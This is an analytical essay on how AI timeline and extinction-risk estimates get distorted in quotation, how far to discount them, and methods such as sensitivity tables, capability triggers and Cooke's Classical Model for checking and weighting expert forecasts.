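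Anthropic's submission gives no probability. Redwood notes that "we expect" suggests more than 50 percent, while other statements by Anthropic and Amodei use weaker phrases such as "could" or "pretty well on track", which might mean 25 percent. It assumes that Anthropic meant about 50 percent. Under Redwood's test, the forecast will clearly have failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of the following: automate AI research, automate most remote scientific work within a given company, or automate the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs.

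In autumn 2025 Redwood put the chance that Anthropic's predicted date would prove right at about 6 percent. One of its main reasons was METR's trend, which implied a time horizon of 16 hours at 50 percent success by the end of 2026. By November 2026 the longest horizon was about a working week, more than twice that, so the 6 percent is probably too low now. Anthropic's date is still early even compared with the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, whose members expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and, possibly later, AI that can do all white-collar work.

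Amodei's earlier forecasts give a little evidence of his accuracy. He predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by sometime between June and September 2025. Redwood judged that this had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. One miss on a vaguely defined measure is weak evidence about a different forecast, but no one can check his 25 percent estimate at all.

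Redwood's account is much more careful than most quotations. Redwood reproduces the forecast in Anthropic's words and warns that many employees may not share the company's view. The account's title is less careful, changing "powerful AI" to "AGI" and "late 2026 or early 2027" to "by early 2027".

### How numbers change in quotation

The same kinds of change recur in numbers with very different origins, and some of them alter the estimate a great deal.

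Press coverage can make the event an estimate describes sound worse than the forecaster said. Amodei gave 25 percent to things going "really, really badly". Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", and Windows Central wrote of "a 25 percent chance of AI dooming us all". It isn't publicly known how many of his bad futures Amodei thinks would end in extinction, but if he thought one in five would, his probability of extinction would be 5 percent.

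The 2022 survey's 5 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, but AI Impacts' own summary gives the figure without that assumption. The omission matters little to someone who is nearly sure such machines will be built, but someone who gives them a 50 percent chance would have to halve the figure to get an overall probability.

Quotations can also leave out the period an estimate covers. In September 2026 Axios listed Hinton's 10 to 20 percent beside Hubinger's "over 10%" as evidence that others had long shared Hubinger's position. Hinton's estimate covered 30 years, while Hubinger's covered ten. If the yearly risk were constant, 10 percent over ten years would become 27 percent over 30, well above Hinton's range.

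People who quote the survey have overstated the number and role of its respondents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in The New York Times in 2023 that "over 700 top academics" had answered the question about losing control of AI. The actual number was 162, as Sundin points out. The respondents had written conference papers, and the survey did not select them for seniority. Speakers also overstated their role by asking audiences whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10 percent risk of a crash. Most respondents had not built the systems they were asked about, because those systems did not yet exist.

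Quoted estimates can be out of date. *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) gives Amodei's range as 10 to 25 percent, which comes from an October 2023 post. By September 2025 he was giving a single figure of 25 percent, so the older range makes him look less worried than his latest statement does.

Quoting an estimate can reduce a range to a single number. Macao News reported that Hinton had raised his estimate from 10 percent to "as much as 20 percent", which keeps only the upper end of his new range of 10 to 20 percent. The estimate may not have risen at all. If the earlier figure was his 10 percent within 20 years, a constant yearly risk would make it about 15 percent within 30 years, the middle of the new range. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, similarly presents Hubinger's lower limit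 of ">10%" as his estimate.

Misquoting an estimate's deadline can distort it more than leaving the deadline out. Shendruk's article, which argues that such figures deserve less trust, first quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, then describes the estimate as a greater than 10 percent chance "by 2030". The mistake may come from Coxon, who had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". At a constant yearly risk, 10 percent by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 percent over the full ten years, so the error roughly doubles Hubinger's estimate.

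### Quoting a number with its limits

The forecasting company FutureSearch shows that a short publication can quote many estimates without leaving out their ranges or what they predict. Its chart tracks the estimates of 15 forecasters and groups, including Amodei, Kokotajlo and Metaculus, from 2023 to April 2026. FutureSearch chose people who had published at least two precise forecasts with a range, and the chart includes approximate ranges as well as medians. FutureSearch gives one definition of the event, which is that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

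FutureSearch also admits that the definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the researchers, but it doesn't name them, so a reader can't exclude them. It warns that it rounded the dates when forecasts were made to four points in time, and that a forecast marked "late 2025" may come from January 2026. The headline question is when AI will automate "all cognitive labor", but the definition covers only most of it.

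## Whether and how far to discount these numbers

A reader who has traced a number back to somebody's judgment still has to decide how far to rely on it. People often say that they discount such numbers, which can mean three different things:

- Widening the range: the reader keeps the central estimate but allows for larger errors on both sides.
- Shifting the centre: the reader moves the estimate itself, for example to a later date or a lower probability.
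- Reducing the weight: the reader leaves the estimate alone but lets it count for less beside other evidence.

Different ways of discounting a forecast can push a decision in opposite directions. Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 1 percent. A reader who widens the range, treating 0.1, 1 and 10 percent as equally likely to be right, gets an average of 3.7 percent, nearly four times the forecast. A reader who shifts the centre to 0.1 percent cuts the estimate tenfold. A reader who averages the forecast with a rival forecast of 0.2 percent gets 0.6 percent.

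### The case against extinction probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should give extinction probabilities no weight at all. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology has the subtitle "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". By this they mean that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their argument runs as follows:

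1. No past cases resemble human extinction caused by AI, so nobody can count how often it happens.
2. No accepted theory describes it, so nobody can calculate its probability.
3. Nobody can check who is good at forecasting unique or very rare events, so a forecaster's record can't vouch for the number.
4. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject.
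5. Therefore no existing estimate of extinction risk justifies a costly policy such as restricting AI development.

They accept that a lack of past cases is a matter of degree. Insurers can choose comparisons fairly easily, and political forecasters find it harder. For AI, the candidates include animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, which have little bearing on whether people could lose control of a machine.

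Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus when she replied to the essay, points out that governments already have to judge risks with few precedents, such as nuclear escalation. She also cites a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined forecast rose from 34 percent on 15 December 2021 to 45 percent on 28 January 2022 and 70 percent on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is one success, chosen by someone with an interest in the site, and wars have many more precedents than AI catastrophes do, but it does show that a probability for a single event can be informative.

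Any estimate from past cases also depends on the cases chosen. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a response to a different sceptic, Scott Alexander notes that about a hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. He also notes that a more intelligent species in the human line has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. The example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise, but it also counts against treating zero as the natural starting point.

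Estimates of extreme risks can be unreliable even when data are plentiful. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular pattern. Extending that pattern to a death toll equal to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. The data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more, so a slight change in the pattern could make the estimate a thousand times lower.

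Asteroid risk can be estimated from a usable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can infer how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests help physicists estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the nearest equivalents are compute models. Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's model got the overall picture right and mainly misjudged one growth rate, which later researchers could find and correct. That is a fair defence of using rough theory for timelines, but not for extinction, because compute models don't cover whether people would keep control of the systems.

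Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always states that probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to show which is more skilled under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the squared-gap rule.

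Those figures depend on the mix of questions, because only one event in a hundred falls in the range where the two forecasters differ. A test of only very rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1 percent chance and none happens, the forecaster is probably overestimating, because a true 1 percent chance would produce that result only about 5 percent of the time. Researchers can therefore detect a general habit of overstating rare dangers, but they can't show that someone who avoids the habit with floods and bee stings also avoids it with AI.

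### Uncertainty in both directions

Alexander wrote his essay in response to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, that extinction is a "distant possibility" and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander calls the step from "nobody knows" to "it will be fine" the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He gives the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship approach Earth, and argues that not knowing its purpose would be no reason to relax.

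Alexander's own rule of assigning 50 percent under total ignorance is less convincing, because the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. Dividing the future into extinction and survival gives extinction 50 percent, while dividing it into four outcomes, one of them extinction, gives it 25. He rejects this kind of counting when other people use it to reach a low figure.

The argument about hidden numbers is stronger. Alexander points out that "distant possibility" could mean 33 percent, 5 percent or 1 percent, and Hickman makes the same complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor's word "negligible". Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident of that either.

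Stating numbers also exposes mistakes. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the extinction risk at one in a million, gives a 1 percent chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures contradict each other, because 1 percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, already ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction. A reader can find it with one multiplication, but couldn't if the sceptic had only called extinction "very unlikely".

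Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander's defence of probabilities for one-off events, but they dispute whether today's extinction estimates are good enough for public policy. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander concedes that a probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, since 50 percent is the right answer both for a fair coin and for a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. He thinks people who want to know about the evidence should ask, but officials who receive only the number "3 percent" may not know that they need to.

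The table shows where each premise holds.

| Premise | Extinction probabilities | Timelines for the next few years |
|---|---|---|
| No past cases | Holds | Mostly fails, because forecasters have years of test results and earlier forecasts |
| No theory | Holds | Holds in part, because trends are not laws and can bend |
| No check on skill | Holds for AI, though researchers can test skill on other rare events | Fails, because many results arrive within months |

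Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, but they still worry that the events are ambiguous or too easy to achieve. For example, Metaculus users gave a 96 percent chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in three subjects.

For extinction, then, the argument gives governments good reason not to base a costly restriction on 3 percent or any other single figure, but no reason to act as if the figure were zero. The conclusion also depends on the fourth premise, that those who want to restrict AI must justify doing so and those who want to go ahead need not. Someone who thinks building a possibly dangerous technology also imposes a risk on people without their consent will ask both sides for a justification.

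### Why "later and lower" is not a safe rule

The record on dates doesn't support shifting every AI date later and every risk lower, as many sceptical readers do. The 2022 tournament's forecasters expected slower AI progress than occurred, and Cotra's compute model had effective compute growing about three times too slowly each year. AI 2027 was too fast instead. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that actual progress was about 65 percent of the pace it predicted, and later put the figure nearer 75 percent. Always moving dates earlier would be no safer, since the tournament's forecasters expected climate technology to improve much faster than it did.

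The likely direction of error in a risk estimate depends on how people produced it. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant Yellowstone eruption within 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that it won't happen, so he says 5 percent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. This kind of modesty pushes quick guesses about rare events upwards, whereas multiplying a long chain of cautious probabilities pushes the answer downwards. A reader with no reason to suspect an error in a particular direction should widen the range and leave the centre unchanged.

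### A procedure for checking a number

The following steps apply to a date or a probability:

1. Find the original source and the sentence in which the number first appeared.
2. Write down the event, the deadline and any condition.
3. List the inputs and mark each one as measured or judged.
4. Change the input that matters most, within the range that informed people defend.
5. Check when the forecaster made the estimate and whether they have revised it.
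6. Look for dependence between this number and others that seem to confirm it.
7. Ask whether the decision at hand changes across the resulting range.

The last step often saves the most work, because if the same choice is best across the whole range, nobody has to settle which number is right.

### Checking a date

Take the claim that AI will take over coding in May 2028.

The date comes from the simplified uplift model that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026. It is the model's output for Kokotajlo's median inputs, but his actual forecast was November 2027. The date is for the arrival of an Automated Coder and assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

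All three inputs are judgements. Two of them, today's uplift of 2 and the doubling time of 5 months, draw on Anthropic's staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and concluded that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The third input, a finishing uplift of 20, is a guess.

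The date depends mostly on the doubling time and on today's uplift. The more a reader trusts the staff surveys, the higher the uplift and the shorter the doubling time they should choose, so the table changes both together. It counts from August 2026.

| Doubling time | Uplift today 1.2 | Uplift today 2 | Uplift today 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | July 2028 | November 2027 | May 2027 |
| 5 months | May 2029 | May 2028 | September 2027 |
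| 10 months | February 2032 | Early 2030 | November 2028 |

A consistently sceptical reader gets the date at the bottom left, and one who consistently believes the numbers gets the date at the top right, so the full range runs from May 2027 to February 2032. Changing one input at a time would have missed both ends.

Kokotajlo moved his median earlier in April and August 2026, and in November Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. May 2028 is therefore out of date, and the newer forecasts point to an earlier date.

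The revision rests mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which itself has a wide range. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared growth in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 with growth over the previous year and a half. The ratio was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

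Applying METR's 80 percent share for AI, again on a logarithmic scale, shows what each ratio would mean:

| Overall pace compared with the past | Part due to AI |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 2.9 | 2.3 |

The forecasters used 1.7. At 1.3, the case for revising their simulation would be much weaker. METR did not rely on the benchmark ratio alone, but Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from weighing its other evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, which favours the earlier dates.

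The staff surveys, the benchmark index behind METR's estimate and the automation graph used in November all come from Anthropic, so three forecasts that draw on them are closer to one source than to three independent ones.

Suppose a government is considering a team of inspectors for AI companies, which would take 18 months to set up and cost $50 million a year. If it starts in December 2026, the team will be ready in June 2028. If automated coding then arrives in February 2032, the government will have paid about $180 million for a team it didn't yet need. If automated coding arrives in May 2027, the team will be a year late, and waiting would make it later still. Starting now is the better choice across the range unless $180 million is large compared with the harm that inspectors could prevent. The range does matter for a one-year halt to AI development, which costs about the same whichever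 date is right but does far more good if the date is 2027 than if it is 2032.

After these steps, the reader should widen the date to a range of about five years, favor the earlier part of that range because of the November evidence, and count the forecasts based on Anthropic's data as roughly one source.

### Checking a risk

Take the claim that experts see a 3 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

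The 3 percent figure is the median probability that AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave for AI causing human extinction by 2100, where extinction includes a fall in population to about 5,000. The question set no conditions, so each forecaster had to guess how much people would do to prevent the disaster. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that this makes such figures hard to use. An official who wants to know what a safety measure would achieve needs estimates of the risk with and without it, which the 3 percent figure doesn't provide.

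**Inputs.** The tournament measured opinions, and nothing else.

The figure depends mainly on who answers and perhaps on the answer format. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25 percent or less and a quarter gave 12 percent or more, while the superforecasters' 75th percentile was only 1 percent. A new answer format that included examples of rare events cut the public's median to 1 in 30 million, but nobody knows how far it would move the experts' median.

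The experts answered in 2022, and AI has since advanced faster than they expected. Anyone who thinks faster progress makes AI more dangerous therefore has a reason to raise the estimate somewhat.

A new panel that also said 3 percent would add less support than it seemed to, because forecasters can influence one another. The tournament's participants read one another's forecasts and could earn bonuses for predicting them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the tournament's published medians could become the obvious guess if it were repeated. titotal describes how this can happen without rewards. A prominent thinker guesses 5 percent, a few others start from that figure, and later arrivals take it for the moderate view.

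**Decision.** A simple calculation shows which policies depend on the figure. Suppose a government values preventing one death at $10 million, and a measure would remove one hundredth of the risk. With 8 billion people alive, the benefit is the risk × 1/100 × 8 billion × $10 million. Compare a measure that costs $8 billion with one that costs $8 trillion:

| Estimate of the risk | Benefit | $8 billion measure | $8 trillion measure |
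|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (experts' 75th percentile) | $96 trillion | Worth it | Worth it |
| 3% (experts' median) | $24 trillion | Worth it | Worth it |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | $3 trillion | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 0.25% (experts' 25th percentile) | $2 trillion | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 1 in 30 million (public, second format) | $27 million | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The cheaper measure breaks even at a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the more expensive one at 1 in 100. A government that rejects the cheaper measure as poor value is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 100,000 or the measure wouldn't work, even if it has never stated a probability. The dispute between experts and superforecasters affects only the case for the more expensive measure.

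Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because, with billions of lives at stake, even a tiny probability can seem to justify drastic action. The table partly supports their worry, because the benefit depends as much on the assumption that a measure removes a hundredth of the risk as on the probability. If the cheaper measure removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, its break-even point would rise to 1 in 1,000. A measure's effect is often easier to investigate than the risk of extinction, so officials may learn more by studying the effect.

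### Policies that don't need one probability

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay added that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. Otherwise, a government could meet the standard with measures that would be useless in the worst case.

Some people who work on AI governance doubt that such policies are always available. Someone who expects AGI within a few years has reason to work with the current government, while someone who expects it in 30 years can build expertise first, and a compromise may serve both badly. They add that doing nothing is also a bet. The objection is strongest for one-off choices such as a career. Governments can take several measures at once and can prepare costly ones without using them yet.

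A government or company can rely less on long-range forecasts by setting a trigger, which means deciding in advance what it will do when a measured capability reaches a certain level. The forecast then affects only how early to prepare. Suppose a response takes 10 months and must be ready when coding uplift reaches 20. If uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, it will double twice in that time, so preparation has to start when it is a quarter of 19, at an uplift of about 5.8. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, preparation has to start at about 3.6. A trigger still relies on a forecast, but only of the next year's growth, which people can check.

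Anthropic's experience shows how a trigger can become a dispute about measurement. The company's early warning threshold is AI that speeds up its research by a factor of 2. In its public report in August 2026, the company said the speed-up was "not yet" that large. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had passed the threshold. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

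The rule for handling uncertainty can matter as much as the threshold. METR's later benchmark ratio was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With a threshold of 2, that result would set off a trigger based on the upper end of the interval, but not one based on the best estimate or the lower end. Whoever writes the trigger has to choose among these rules before the result comes in, and should name an outside measurer who can publish the evidence. The test must also still be able to measure further improvement, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated.

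### Scoring the experts

Officials who need judgments about the next few years can also ask a standing panel, and other fields have long experience of deciding which members to trust. Engineers, nuclear safety analysts and public health agencies use a method called the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed. It has four steps:

1. Each expert answers the questions of interest by giving a low, a middle and a high value, usually the points that the expert thinks the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below.
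2. Each expert also answers seed questions in the same form. The organisers know the answers to these, or will know them soon.
3. The organisers score each expert for statistical accuracy, meaning how well the stated ranges match the true values, and for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges.
4. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight and average the experts' distributions with those weights.

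An expert's weight depends mostly on accuracy. Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions with ranges that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time, and the first expert's ranges contain it nine times but the second's only four. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tries, so the second expert's weight would be close to zero. The method therefore discounts an expert's numbers by weight, and the test justifies the discount. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of childbirth injuries, contrasts this method with committees, which tend to push their members towards agreement and so hide the uncertainty.

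A study of frail patients with broken hips shows how much the weighting of experts can change an estimate. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* reports that only two of nine clinicians were well calibrated on 14 seed questions. Both were surgeons in training, so seniority was a poor guide to calibration, and together they received 93 percent of the weight. Across the cases described, the estimated chance of death within 30 days ranged from 20.7 to 62.7 percent with equal weights and from 11.9 to 50.8 percent with performance weights.

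The evidence that the method works better than simple averaging is good but not conclusive. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 past studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, and scored the results with the method's own formula. A later test across 62 studies avoided the first problem by setting the weights on some seed questions and checking them on others. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise”*, written by researchers who use the method, cites that test as support for it.

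A panel on AI could use questions that resolve within months. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which estimated how much disease comes from contaminated food, describes the standard seed question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but will be known later. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel already asks questions like this, such as what METR's longest time horizon will be at the end of the year. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports advice that a panel probably needs more than ten seed questions, and notes that each extra one takes up the experts' time.

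Experts' forecasts are especially hard to score on AI, because one cause can drive many of the answers. If language models improve faster than expected, the answers to ten benchmark questions may all fall above the experts' ranges. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows why this distorts the scores. The method counts the ten answers as separate evidence, though they amount to little more than one surprise, and every expert's results shift in the same direction. The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament had the same weakness. A panel could reduce it by mixing benchmark questions with others about revenue, robots, chip prices or new laws.

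Seed questions have to resemble the questions of interest. A panel can find many that resemble the question of when an Automated Coder will arrive, but for human extinction it can at best use questions about rarer and rarer accidents. A high score on those would show only that an expert handles small probabilities well.
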